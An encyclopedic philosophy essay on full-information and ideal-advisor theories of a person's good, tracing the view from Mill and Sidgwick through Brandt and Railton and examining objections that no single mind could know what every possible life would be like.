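# Full-Information Accounts of a Person's Good and the Objection That No Single Self Can Know Everything

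## Why a person's good might be what she would want if informed

On a full-information account, something is good for a person if she would want it knowing everything relevant to the options open to her. "Good for her" here means good for her well-being: it makes her own life go better, whether or not it makes her a better person or helps anyone else. Full-information accounts go back to the nineteenth century, and David Sobel, in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), counts Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls, Peter Railton and several other prominent moral philosophers among those who developed or endorsed them. In the mid-1990s a group of critics, including Sobel, argued that nobody could be informed in the way these accounts require, or that anybody who was would be too unlike the actual person to speak for her. The dispute also bears on Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 suggestion that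 a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if humanity "knew more", among other conditions.

### The simplest desire theory and its failures

Full-information accounts are desire theories, which hold that something is good for a person because she wants it, or would want it under stated conditions. The simplest version has no conditions. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014) describes it as the view that what is good in itself for people is getting what they want, and what makes their lives go worse is wanting something that does not come about. A person gets what she wants, in this sense, if the wanted state of affairs occurs, even if she does not feel satisfied by it. Objective theories, the main rivals, hold that at least some goods (knowledge and friendship are the usual examples) benefit a person whatever her attitude to them.

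Suppose a thirsty woman mistakes a glass of bleach for water and wants to drink what is in the glass. The simplest theory, that a person's good is whatever she wants, implies that drinking it would be good for her. This is plainly wrong, because the bleach would poison her. Sobel imagines the opposite case, in which he would love pineapple if he tasted it but has no desire to taste it now. The theory implies that eating pineapple would not benefit him, but it seems that it would.

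Defenders of the simplest theory can answer the bleach case by counting only intrinsic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. The woman wants the contents of the glass only as a means to quenching her thirst. Heathwood offers a case that this restriction does not exclude. A man longs for a slice of cherry pie for its own sake, unaware that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. But Heathwood does not think this case forces a change in the theory either. Eating the pie may be good in itself for the man and still be bad for him all things considered, because the allergic reaction will frustrate many of his other desires, such as his desires not to feel sick and to go on a hike.

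This is a good reply, and it makes cases of harm weaker evidence against the simplest theory than they first appear. The pineapple case is harder for the theory to handle, since there is no present desire for pineapple. A defender could answer that Sobel already wants pleasant tastes in general and that pineapple would satisfy this want. That answer may work for pineapple, but it is less convincing when a person has no conception of a way of life and none of her existing wants would lead her to it.

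### From Mill to Railton

Most desire theorists have responded by counting what a person would want if she were informed, rather than what she actually wants. They disagree about how informed she has to be and what she has to know.

The model for these accounts is John Stuart Mill's proposal that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by competent judges, people acquainted with both. Sobel generalises the test to a single person and her options. If she is fully acquainted with two options and prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, then that one contributes more to her well-being, no matter what other properties the two have. This departs from Jeremy Bentham, who had identified a person's good with pleasure. Nothing is good for everyone by definition under Sobel's test, because the acquainted person's preference settles what is good for her.

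In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick wrote that if we interpret "good" by reference to desire, we must identify it with what a person would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what attaining it would be like. An intellectual forecast alone would not be enough, since someone can know every fact about a job in a distant city and still misjudge how it will feel to live there. Sidgwick did not in the end accept this view, as Heathwood notes, but later writers adopted his formulation.

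Rawls applied this idea to whole lives. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), a person's good depends on the most rational long-term plan of life for her. She would choose this plan if she knew all the relevant facts, thought carefully about what it would be like to live out each plan open to her, and so found the one that would best realise her more fundamental desires.

Brandt's 1979 version assesses desires one at a time. A desire is rational if it would survive, or arise from, what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person confronts her desires with vivid representations of the facts. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, recounts how Brandt meant people to use this test. A Harvard professor weighing an offer from Los Angeles should ask himself whether he would prefer the new position after cognitive psychotherapy. Murphy (1999) points out that Brandt requires only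 knowledge of established facts, whereas Sidgwick and Railton appeal to perfect or full information.

Railton sets the most elaborate condition. In "Facts and Values" (1986), he held that a person's good is what she would want herself to want or pursue if she contemplated her present situation while "fully and vividly informed" about herself and her circumstances. She would also have to be free of cognitive error and of lapses in instrumental rationality, the skill of fitting means to ends.

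Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reconstructs why the requirements accumulate in this way. Knowing all about one option does not help a person who knows nothing about the alternatives, so she needs information about every life available to her. She also needs to be able to understand that information and be rational enough to form her desires based on it. Finally, she needs to know how the options would affect her, which in Shemmer's reconstruction means that she must have experienced all of those lives. Each addition looks harmless, but together they describe someone quite unlike any actual human being.

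### From wanting to advising

Railton's formula oddly repeats "want" in the phrase "want himself to want". A simpler account would define a person's good as whatever her informed self wants for herself, but that account has problems in ordinary cases.

A woman who wants to see a film this evening but does not know when it starts would benefit from looking up the times. Her fully informed self already knows them and has no wish to look them up. If the woman's good were what her informed self wanted for herself in her informed state, it would not include looking up the times. More generally, Railton (1986) notes in a footnote to *Moral Realism* that a fully informed person presumably wants no more information, because there is no more to be had, but might still want to want it if he were back in the place of his less informed self.

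Differences of taste and training cause the same difficulty. Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, remarked that giving him caviar now would do him no favour, even if he would want it with a fully educated palate, because he might need that education to appreciate it. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. The informed self's desire to solve hard problems has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well.

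So Railton asks the informed self a different question. He starts with an actual person, A, and gives him unlimited powers of thought and imagination, together with full knowledge of his own constitution, capacities, circumstances and history and of the laws that govern them. We then ask the resulting person, A+, what he would want A to want, or to seek, if he were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances. Philosophers now call A+ in this role an ideal advisor, the fully informed and rational version of a person, whose wishes for the actual self fix or reveal what is good for that self. In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) writes of a "birds-eye point of view" on a person's possible lives that would take in every point of view she would have in leading them. Murphy observes that, of Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton, only Railton makes the relevant wants second-order,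 meaning wants about what to want.

Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk to settle his stomach. Lonnie is dehydrated but, as often happens with tourists, can't tell. Milk is hard to digest and would make both his stomach and his dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus, his informed counterpart, knows all this, as well as how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids and how quickly they would help him. So Lonnie-Plus, who need not be thirsty himself, might come to desire that he would want clear liquids rather than milk if he were in Lonnie's place.

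Railton adds a second traveller, Tad, who is in the same state but happens to want clear liquids and drinks them. Tad perks up and Lonnie stays listless. Both men acted on their wants, but Railton says Tad did better because his wants matched his interests more closely. He takes this to show that facts about a person's good can explain events, as other natural facts do.

Lonnie's case makes the advisor's job look easier than it is. He wants to feel better but is wrong about how, and Lonnie-Plus corrects him about the means. The bleach case is similar. In neither case does information change what the person ultimately cares about, though a full-information account implies that it may. Rawls's plans of life and Brandt's professor come closer to the harder cases, where a person has to decide what to live for and facts about her digestion are of little help.

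Treating the informed self as an advisor also raises a problem. Shemmer compares the informed self to a man who wants his neighbour to sweep their shared path more often. We learn about the man's own goals from his wish, but very little about what is good for the neighbour. Similarly, we can learn about the actual self's good from what the advisor wants for her only if we assume that the advisor wishes her well. Shemmer argues that writing this assumption into the theory makes it circular, because wishing someone well means wanting what is good for her, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

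### Two intuitions

Full-information accounts have remained appealing despite a long series of counterexamples. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) suggests that this is partly because they seem to accommodate two powerful intuitions at once, one motivational and one epistemological.

The motivational intuition is that a person's good must connect with what moves her. Railton held that whatever is intrinsically valuable for someone must be something he would find compelling or attractive to some degree, at least if he were rational and aware. Philosophers call this requirement internalism about a person's good. Heathwood finds it hard to believe that we could benefit someone by giving her things that leave her utterly unimpressed and always will. Anyone who shares this intuition has a reason not to respond to the bleach and pineapple examples by switching to an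 objective list of goods.

The epistemological intuition is that informed wants improve on uninformed ones. Sobel's reason is that when a person wants something under a false impression of what it would be like, her desire is in a sense for the thing as she imagines it, not as it is. People also seem to treat their own wants this way. Someone who wants to become a surgeon may wonder whether it would be good for her. Railton says such doubts typically arise because a person suspects that she knows too little about the thing she wants, about herself or about the world, or that a few striking features have captivated her. Her doubt would ease if she learned that, with full information, she would still want herself to want it, and deepen if she learned that she would not.

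An ideal advisor seems to satisfy both intuitions, because she knows everything the actual self does not but starts from the actual self's motives. Desire theorists who accept this must also accept some unappealing results. Rawls imagined a gifted man whose aim in life is to count blades of grass in parks and on well-trimmed lawns, and more information would not obviously change his mind. Railton concedes that some people may be made in such a way that they need rather unattractive things to flourish. He would sooner call such ends immoral or philistine than deny that they could be good for someone.

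### Defining a person's good, or finding it out

Philosophers can use an ideal advisor in two ways. In the constitutive use, the advisor's wishes define what is good for the actual self, so clear liquids are good for Lonnie because Lonnie-Plus would want him to want them. In the epistemic use, the wishes are only evidence of what is good. Clear liquids are good for Lonnie for some other reason, which Lonnie-Plus has probably noticed because he knows so much. A 2005 blog post, *Ideal Decisions*, treats the choice between these uses as a variant of the question in Plato's *Euthyphro* of whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious or whether it is pious because they love it.

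Sobel makes the same distinction when he says that desires may either "ground" a person's good or merely "track" it. Only a view on which desires ground a person's good is a desire theory. He discusses an analogy that the philosopher David Enoch uses to challenge desire theorists to explain why they idealize desires at all. We charge a watch's battery because we want the watch to track the time, and we would have no such reason if its reading determined the time. Welfare economists face a similar choice, and *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* distinguishes theories on which satisfying preferences constitutes welfare from approaches that treat preferences as evidence of it.

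Railton is harder to classify than his reputation suggests. "Facts and Values" seems to define a person's good by what she would want if informed, but "Moral Realism" denies that the wishes of Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed Lonnie, make it true that Lonnie has an interest in clear liquids. It is true because of facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances, which Lonnie-Plus would rely on. Railton compares a physicist who knows all the relevant laws and conditions and judges that a sample of uranium has a one in five chance of decaying at a certain rate. The chance explains the judgment, not the reverse. Even so, Railton picks out the relevant facts about Lonnie by their power to shape what Lonnie-Plus would want, so his account still needs Lonnie-Plus.

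In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued that the approach is unworkable because no single mind could grasp what each life open to a person would be like for her. Rosati also argued that a mind that did grasp all this might be so changed by it that its wishes would no longer show what is good for her.

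## What full information would have to include

Whether anyone could be fully informed depends on what counts as information, and writers do not all agree on this. On the least demanding reading, a fully informed person knows every true proposition that bears on her options. A more demanding reading adds vividness, so she must also picture what those propositions describe clearly enough for it to affect her. The most demanding reading requires acquaintance, or knowing what an experience is like rather than knowing facts about it. Railton explicitly asks for vividness, while Mill's competent judges and Sobel's test both rely on acquaintance.

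These readings can lead to different conclusions about the same person. Adrian Piper, in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, imagines being twenty and wanting to start smoking. She knows that at sixty she will greatly fear dying from lung cancer, but sixty is too far away for her to worry much about it now. So a twenty-year-old can know the relevant proposition and still want to smoke. Knowing it may affect her plans (she might resolve to quit at thirty), but it doesn't change her desire to start.

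Suppose she spends several evenings picturing the scan, the wait for the result and the conversation with her children. She learns no new proposition, yet she may well find that she no longer wants to start. Acquaintance could strengthen or weaken her desire to smoke. If she knew from the inside what the fear at sixty is like, she would probably want to smoke even less. But she would also know what the first cigarette of the day is like for a long-time smoker, and that might bring some of the desire back. A theorist who defines her good as what she would want with "full information" has therefore not settled whether smoking would be good for her.

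### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Brandt gave the most detailed account of how vivid information could change a desire, through a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, a person confronts one of her intrinsic desires with the relevant available information. She must represent this information to herself repeatedly, in an "ideally vivid" way and at an appropriate time.

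Nothing else may influence her while she does this. Brandt rules out the prestige of another person, evaluative language, extrinsic rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. Therapists use many such methods, but Brandt thinks each could bring in somebody's values. A desire is irrational if this process would extinguish it, and rational otherwise.

Brandt needed these exclusions because he wanted to replace talk of what is "good" with talk of what people "rationally desire". The replacement would achieve little if the definition of a rational desire already contained a value judgment. Under his rules, a therapist could have the twenty-year-old look at the same X-ray every day for a month but could not tell her that smoking is a foolish habit, even if that were true.

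Brandt acknowledged that people learn some desires so firmly at an early age that nothing will extinguish them, and he classed those desires as rational. Sennett objects that this makes a compulsive eater's desire for food rational even when he fully understands the danger. It also makes an alcoholic's desire to drink rational when he cannot control it even after he has lost his job and his family and friends have left him. Sennett suggests that we might call a desire neither rational nor irrational if cognitive psychotherapy has no effect on it.

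Brandt has a partial answer. The alcoholic presumably also wants his family back, and that desire may also survive the process and outweigh the craving. Railton's version handles the case more easily because the informed self gives advice. The alcoholic's informed self may still crave a drink while wanting his actual self not to want one.

### One fact, many pictures

The phrase "ideally vivid" implies that each fact has a best representation. Velleman objected that a person can represent the same fact in many ways, which may motivate her differently. If Brandt's Harvard professor took the job in Los Angeles, for example, he might have an hour's drive each way. He can picture himself stuck in traffic with a lecture to give, or alone with the radio where nobody can reach him. Both pictures may be accurate and equally vivid, but one could make him want the job less and the other could make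 him want it more.

Asking the professor to imagine the drive more vividly does not help, since he could make either picture more vivid. A defender of Brandt could instead require him to consider every accurate picture of every fact. But there is no obvious end to these pictures, and his preference might depend on which one he dwelt on last.

A more modest defence is to accept that a person's good is sometimes indeterminate. Los Angeles is better for the professor if he would prefer it however he accurately pictured it. If his preference changes depending on which accurate picture he forms, then neither job is determinately better. This is reasonable for two jobs of similar merit, where few people would expect an exact answer. Nobody knows how often preferences would change in this way, but if they did in most of life's large choices, the defence would be weaker, because the theory would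 give no answer in the cases where people most want one.

### Learning and mere influence

Brandt's test is causal. We expose a person to information and see how her desires respond. But her desires may change because she has learned something or because the exposure has affected her in some other way, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two.

Suppose a woman looks forward to dinner with her friends every Friday. Before each dinner she pictures, accurately and as vividly as she can, what the food will look like an hour later in everybody's stomach. After a few months she no longer wants to go. If we look only at causes and effects, her desire was irrational, because true information extinguished it. But she knew how digestion worked all along, and picturing it put her off the food without revealing anything that makes the dinners worse for her than she had thought.

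Piper makes this kind of complaint in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, where she charges Brandt with conflating conditioning, which works by association, with deliberation, which works by reasoning. In her view, he has shown how to tell psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, which is not the same as telling rational desires from irrational ones.

Brandt did try to limit his test. Piper quotes him, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, as saying that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated self-stimulation "would actually diminish it". She replies that this does not separate the desires that would actually go from those that conceivably could, because "would" still concerns a hypothetical situation. She dismisses the distinction too quickly, because the answer to a hypothetical question can depend on actual facts. Whether a glass would break if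 dropped depends on what the glass is actually like, and Brandt can say that whether a desire would diminish depends in the same way on the person's actual psychology. This doesn't help him with the Friday dinners, however, because that desire really would diminish.

To exclude facts about digestion as irrelevant to whether the dinners are good for the woman, Brandt would need a standard of relevance beyond a fact's power to change her desires. If that standard is whether a fact bears on the dinners being good for her, then his account uses the word "good", which he set out to replace.

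A better reply uses the idea of a mistaken expectation. Both the diner and the twenty-year-old smoker already knew the facts that they later pictured. But the smoker had underestimated how bad the fear at sixty would be, and picturing it made her expectation more accurate. The diner had rightly expected pleasant evenings, until she spoiled them. So the defender can count a change of desire as learning only when it comes from a more accurate expectation of what the option would be like. This standard contains no value judgment, and Brandt could perhaps accept it. But vividness now matters only as a means to accuracy about experience, so the defender has moved from vivid information towards acquaintance.

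### Judging a life without living it

To know what her options would be like, a person may have to live them. The experience requirement is the claim that some lives can be properly judged only by someone who has lived them. If it is true, the ideal advisor must somehow live those lives herself instead of relying on descriptions, either remembering the earlier lives as she goes or forgetting each one before she starts the next.

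The usual support for this claim is Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has read everything about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. It seems she cannot know what it is like to see red until she sees something red. L. A. Paul extended the point to major decisions in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Richard Pettigrew explains her terms in a blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I*. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she can learn only by having an experience of that type, as tasting Vegemite for the first time does. It is personally transformative if it changes what she values. Having a child may be both, though only the epistemic change affects what an advisor can know.

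Cath (2022), in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, reconstructs Paul's argument about knowledge as having two premises. A person can know what it is like to do something only if she has done it, and she can approximately determine the subjective value of what it is like only if she knows what it is like. So nobody can even roughly estimate the subjective value of what it is like to have a child before having one. Paul concludes that it is not rational to choose parenthood by comparing its subjective value with that of remaining childless. Her argument concerns ordinary people, but it would apply equally to an ideal advisor who knew parenthood only by description.

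Even if the argument is sound, it covers only part of what the advisor has to judge. Paul defines subjective values as the values of what it is like to have experiences. On most desire theories, a person's life can also go better because something she wants happens, whether or not she ever feels the benefit. If a woman wants her research to lead to a cure after her death, her advisor does not need to have lived her life to know whether it does.

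Cath objects to a different part of the argument. He denies that knowing what an experience is like is all or nothing, and distinguishes three grades of this knowledge, which he calls gold, silver and bronze. A soldier who has been to war has gold knowledge of what it is like. Someone who has only read books and listened to veterans has bronze knowledge. An ambulance officer who reads the same books has silver knowledge, because she can relate them to her own experience of treating people in shock with traumatic injuries.

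Paul's first premise is trivially true of gold knowledge, which by definition comes from having had the experience, but it is false of silver and bronze knowledge. The argument is therefore valid only if the second premise is also about gold knowledge, which means that silver and bronze knowledge must never be enough for even a rough estimate. Cath sees no good reason to believe this. A childless person can read about parenthood, talk to parents and draw on similar experiences of her own to imagine being a parent. Cath asks why her estimate could not then be at least roughly right.

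He supports the objection with what he calls the modelling argument. Stephanie has often been on holiday to the Isle of Skye and is deciding whether to go again. Paul allows that Stephanie can decide rationally by imagining another holiday there, since she has had experiences of this type before. But what Stephanie imagines will be a poor copy of the real holiday. Even people with good visual imaginations get less detail from picturing a familiar face than from seeing it, and the gap must be wider for an experience that lasts years and involves many emotions. If an imperfect copy based on past experiences of the same type is good enough, then an imperfect copy based on merely similar experiences could be good enough too. Paul could raise the standard, but if she raised it much, she would have to deny that Stephanie can judge a holiday on Skye.

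Paul could reply that the similar experiences are too different from the missing one to help. Cath accepts this reply where a person lacks a whole sense, or has only restricted access to it, as Mary does before she leaves her room. Elizabeth Harman had described looking after her younger sister as a way of learning something about parenthood, and Paul answered that this was already a type of parenting. Cath finds this answer less convincing, because there will be other experiences close to parenthood that nobody would call parenting and that could still teach a person something about it.

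Cath's argument is convincing against the claim that a person must have lived a life to judge it at all. It is less useful to someone who wants the advisor's wishes to define a person's good. If those wishes are only evidence of what is good, approximate knowledge is acceptable, because evidence can be imperfect. But if they define what is good, an advisor who prefers one of two similar lives because she understands them slightly inaccurately can't be mistaken, since her preference makes that life the better one.

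Railton would avoid this problem by giving the advisor unlimited powers of imagination, which would remove the defects that Cath describes. But if imagining an experience had every felt quality of the real one, it would be hard to say how it differed from having the experience, and the advisor would in effect have lived the life.

### Whether propositions are enough

Anton Tupa took a more radical view in his 2006 doctoral thesis, which defends a desire theory of well-being. He argued that propositional knowledge is enough and that a judge could assess a life flawlessly without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it. He doubted that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense.

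This is partly right. Knowing how pineapple tastes is different from liking it. In Sobel's example, an advisor who had never tasted pineapple could still know as a fact that the person she advises would love it.

Pettigrew's response to Paul shows how facts like this can guide a choice. In decision theory, a person's utility for an outcome is a number that represents how much she values it. Pettigrew notes that someone who has never tasted Vegemite can't consult her utility for eating it, but she can still assign probabilities to what that utility might be. The value of an action A is then

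V(A) = Σ u × p(my utility for A is u),

where the sum runs over the possible utilities u. Suppose she thinks that her utility for tasting Vegemite is equally likely to be −100, −50, 10, 20 or 30, and that leaving it alone is worth 0. The value of tasting it is −18, so she should leave it alone. If her friends tell her that they enjoy it, the higher numbers become more probable and the answer may change.

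Paul worries that other people's testimony may be unreliable, since some societies put strong pressure on parents to say that they are glad to have had children. Pettigrew answers that people can give unreliable evidence less weight, as they do elsewhere. Paul also worries that a person has to decide which people are similar enough to her for their reactions to predict her own. An advisor who knew every true proposition would face neither problem, because she would already know the right number.

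But something has to make that number the right one. If it is right because of how the person would respond once she was acquainted with Vegemite, the number still depends on acquaintance, and the advisor only knows the result. If it is right because of what the advisor herself prefers on the basis of propositions, the number can't be among the propositions she uses to form that preference. So Tupa's view fits the epistemic use of an ideal advisor, in which her wishes are evidence of what is good. It is harder to combine with the constitutive use unless we can explain what the advisor would be responding to when she forms a preference from propositions alone.

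### The speed-dating experiment

Some experimental evidence suggests that people can judge an experience well without having had it. Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, asked undergraduates to predict how they would feel about a five-minute speed date. Some had information about the date itself, while others knew only how another undergraduate had reacted to it. Those who knew only the other person's reaction predicted their own feelings more accurately.

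The paper's abstract gives a sample of 25 for this experiment, while Time reported that 33 women took part, each of whom met a male student. The lower figure may leave out women who only supplied reactions for others to read. A second experiment, with 88 participants, used an evaluation by their peers as the event and found the same result. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* explains that the other person's reaction was useful even though she was a stranger.

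Both the participants and a group of independent judges wrongly believed that information about the event would produce the better predictions. According to Time, participants still preferred to rely on their own predictions after learning how poor they tended to be.

The results count against the idea that only first-hand experience can tell us how much we would enjoy something. They also suggest that the kind of proposition an advisor knows matters. A report of how somebody had reacted to the event was more useful than descriptions of it, so an advisor who knew only facts about events might do worse than one who also knew how people had reacted to them. But those reports would come from people who had been through the events, so the experiment does not show that an advisor could do without anyone's first-hand experience.

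The experiment concerned brief experiences, not whole lives. Students at the same university may respond similarly to five minutes of conversation, but their responses to thirty years in a religious order are likely to differ more. The researchers also measured how people felt about an event, whereas a full-information account is about what a person would want, which may include much besides enjoyment. No participant had to compare two lives that would have given her different values.

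### Could an omniscient advisor deliberate?

Derek Baker argues in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect* that an agent could also know too much, because no agent can be both perfectly rational and omniscient. If a perfectly rational agent knows that she will do something, she cannot deliberate about whether to do it, because the question is already settled. But any perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about something. An omniscient agent knows, for every possible action, whether she will perform it, so she would have nothing to deliberate about.

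One objection is that people often know what they will do because they have deliberated. Baker accepts this and narrows the argument to knowledge that comes from elsewhere, such as a brain scan, a psychological law or an oracle. If a woman knows from the state of her brain that she will mow the lawn, deliberating about it seems pointless. Another objection is that people can know something without being certain of it. A writer may know from experience that he will not finish a paper without a deadline and still sensibly ask whether to finish it, since this time might be different. Baker replies that an omniscient agent would have no such doubts, because she would know that any evidence against her beliefs was misleading.

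David Hunt raised a deeper objection to such arguments. If a woman will mow the lawn, it does not follow that she has to, so treating the matter as out of her hands seems to be a fatalist's mistake. Baker answers that a perfectly rational and omniscient agent would have to reason as a fatalist does, given some weak assumptions about how a rational person's intentions must fit with her beliefs.

He argues against a type of theory he associates with Michael Smith, on which a person has most reason to do whatever her omniscient and perfectly rational counterpart would do or advise. He leaves open whether the argument also threatens theories of a person's good such as Railton's, though he suspects it threatens some of these narrower theories and not others.

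Baker's argument has little force against an advisor who knows only about options. She has to know what each option would be like for the actual self if he took it, but not which option he will take or what she will end up wanting for him. Even if she knew what he would do, she could still wish that he would do something else. For example, Lonnie-Plus may know Lonnie's psychology well enough to be certain that Lonnie is about to drink the milk, and still want him to want clear liquids. Baker's premises concern deliberation about one's own actions, and Lonnie-Plus is not deciding what to drink.

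Baker would resist restricting Smith's agent to the "relevant" facts. Smith wants to explain a person's reasons by what the ideal agent would choose, so he cannot first use those reasons to decide which facts are relevant. The agent's knowledge of her own future action might also change how she responds to other facts, which would make that knowledge relevant in the only sense Smith can use. A theorist of a person's good can avoid this difficulty by leaving out relevance and stipulating that the advisor knows, for each option, what would happen if the actual self took it.

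Predicting one's own choice is a bigger problem for Rawls's account, because his informed person has to deliberate about which plan of life to choose. If she had a complete science of her own mind, she could work out which plan she would choose before considering any of them. A follower of Rawls would have to keep that fact from her, but could do so without hiding anything about what the plans would be like.

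## Whether one mind can hold the experience of every life

Suppose an ideal advisor needs acquaintance with the lives open to the actual self, as well as true propositions about them. In 1994 Sobel argued that she could get this acquaintance in only a few ways, and that none of them would leave her able to judge every life fairly. Rosati also considered letting the advisor learn about the lives by experiencing them, and concluded that this would not work.

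### The argument in steps

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. On a full-information account, what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she accurately knew what each life open to her would be like.
2. Some of these lives are such that only someone who has lived them can properly judge them.
3. Living one life can change how a person experiences another.
4. The advisor must therefore learn about the lives in one of three ways. She can rely on descriptions of them (the report model), live them one after another while remembering the earlier ones (the serial model), or live each one with the others forgotten and then get all the memories back (the amnesia model).
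5. Descriptions are not enough for the lives mentioned in step 2.
6. An advisor who remembers her earlier lives will not experience the later ones as the actual self would.
7. An advisor who gets all her memories back may be unable to judge the lives she remembers, and may not stay sane.
8. So no single advisor can know what every life would be like in the way the account requires.

Step 2 is the experience requirement, which Cath's distinction between gold, silver and bronze knowledge makes harder to defend. If the requirement is false, the report model may be good enough, and the argument fails at this step. Step 3 is hard to deny, at least for some pairs of lives. Sobel considered the amnesia model the most plausible of the three, so step 7 deserves the most scrutiny from a reader who accepts the experience requirement.

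### A first kiss

Sobel's example is a first kiss. Someone who has already had many kisses cannot experience another as their first, but the advisor needs to know what a first kiss would be like for the actual self in each life where it happens.

On the report model, the advisor reads about the first kiss and learns that the couple were sixteen, that it was raining, and that the girl was too excited to eat when she got home. This leaves out a lot if the advisor has never kissed anyone, but if she has, she can fill in much of the rest from memory, as Cath would expect. A first kiss is also short and common, more like a speed date than thirty years of marriage, so the report model probably does better here than it would with a whole life.

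The serial model does much worse. Before the first kiss of her tenth life, the advisor already remembers nine first kisses and all the kisses that followed them. Part of what a first kiss is like comes from not knowing what to expect, and she knows exactly what to expect. Campbell (2006) makes the same point about public events in *Phenomenal Well-Being*. If all the lives include 1963, the news of President Kennedy's assassination can have its genuine effect on the advisor only once, because in every later life she knows that it is coming.

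Taste testers have standard precautions against this kind of problem. In his 2009 paper, Sobel describes a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is about equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. Sobel was explaining why desire theorists look to informed desires at all. But the same precautions would not rescue the serial model, because the advisor cannot clear away the effect of one first kiss before experiencing the next. Varying the order doesn't help either unless she can start each round without remembering the last one, and then she is no longer following the serial model.

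Living the same life several times would not solve the problem. Loeb pointed out that the number of repetitions can affect a person's reactions, for example by making her bored, bitter or indifferent.

The amnesia model avoids these problems. The advisor experiences every first kiss as a first kiss, because each time she has forgotten the others. Campbell compares the process to a dream that seems real while it lasts. On waking, the dreamer vividly recalls the dream, her earlier dreams and the waking time between them, and can tell which was which.

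When the advisor's memories come back, she may remember thousands of first kisses, which is strange but not obviously a problem. Adults who have kissed several people can usually remember the first time, and we don't normally think the later kisses disqualify them from judging whether it was happy. The example is therefore strong evidence against the serial model but fairly weak evidence against the amnesia model.

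### A life that depends on not knowing the others

The amnesia model is harder to apply to some lives. Suppose a woman could either spend her whole life in an isolated mountain village or leave at eighteen and become a journalist in a large city. In the village, she would farm, marry a man she had known since childhood and never seriously consider that she might have lived differently. Much of her contentment would come from never having considered it.

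An advisor who relied on reports could find out how well the villager slept, how often she laughed and what she said about her life. But a full report would also mention that the village is isolated, which plays no part in how the villager sees her life. To her, the village is where people live. The advisor would have to imagine not knowing something she had just read.

On the serial model, an advisor who had already lived as a journalist would move to the village having given up a career. She might enjoy the quiet, but only as a retired journalist does. The defender can fix this by putting the village first, as long as only one life depends on ignorance. If the woman could also have grown up in an equally sheltered island fishing community, only one of the two lives can come first, and the advisor will live the other while remembering that there are different ways to live.

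On the amnesia model, the advisor can live both lives, each in complete ignorance of the other. When she gets her memories back, she remembers never having wondered about the outside world, but she now knows a great deal about it. Sobel's first objection to the model is that suddenly recalling a life from one standpoint may be very different from living it from another. The advisor might remember evenings in the village as dull because she can compare them with evenings in a newsroom, but they were not dull for the villager, who never made that comparison.

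A defender of full-information accounts can fairly ask what is wrong with the comparison, since the villager doesn't know what she is missing and an informed advisor is consulted to correct such ignorance. If the advisor accurately remembers how contented the villager was and still wants the journalist's life for her actual self, the account is working as intended.

But the advisor may instead want the journalist's life because the villager's contentment has faded in her memory, or because it now seems like boredom. In that case she is comparing the journalist's life with an inaccurate memory of the villager's. Sobel's objection is serious only if getting the memories back would cause errors of this kind.

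### Changes of sensibility

On L. A. Paul's account of transformative experience, a person's knowledge of her own past is fairly safe. She may not know what parenthood will be like, but once she is a parent she can still remember what being childless was like. A more recent argument challenges this by appealing to changes in sensibility, which is roughly a person's pattern of emotional responses: what she finds beautiful, funny, disgusting or moving. According to this argument, if her sensibility changes enough, she can lose some of her knowledge of what her earlier experiences were like, as well as her sense of why she felt as she did.

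The argument about knowledge relies on research into memory. People partly reconstruct their memories, even though remembering an event feels like replaying a recording. This reconstruction seems to use largely the same mental processes as imagining the future. The psychologist Linda Levine proposed that people fill gaps in their memory of an emotion with their present opinion of whatever caused it. For example, someone trying to remember how she felt when a politician lost an election would draw on what she thinks of the politician now.

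In several studies, Levine and her colleagues found that the more people's opinions had changed since an emotional event, the less accurately they recalled what they had felt. The effect seemed larger for events further in the past. People rarely misremembered whether a feeling had been good or bad, but they misjudged how strong it had been.

If the advisor's memory worked like this, she would probably remember that the villager was happy but misjudge how happy. That matters a good deal when she has to choose between two good lives. She would also have trouble noticing the error, since a reconstructed memory can feel as vivid as an accurate one.

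However, these studies concern ordinary human memory, and a defender can stipulate that the advisor remembers every feeling at its original strength. The argument about why a person felt as she did is harder to answer with a stipulation. Suppose the villager found the harvest procession the most beautiful event of the year, while the advisor, who has also acquired a journalist's tastes, finds it sentimental. The advisor remembers exactly how strongly the villager felt, but she can't see the procession as beautiful because the banners and the singing strike her as sentimental as soon as she pays attention to them. She can't understand the feeling she remembers, much as someone might remember loving a haircut and not understand why.

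If all that matters about the procession is how much pleasure it gave, perhaps the advisor does not need to understand this. But many people also care whether their feelings fit the things they are about, and would rather be moved by something that deserves it. An advisor who can see nothing in the procession may conclude that the villager's delight was misplaced and give it less weight than she would have with the villager's sensibility. So what she wants for the actual self depends partly on which sensibility she has when she looks back.

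A person can gain a new sensibility without losing the old one. Some people move between very different social worlds and keep a separate sensibility for each, laughing at slapstick with one group of friends and at dry wit with another. The advisor could perhaps be like this on a much larger scale. But she would still have to compare the village with the city, and it isn't clear which sensibility she should use.

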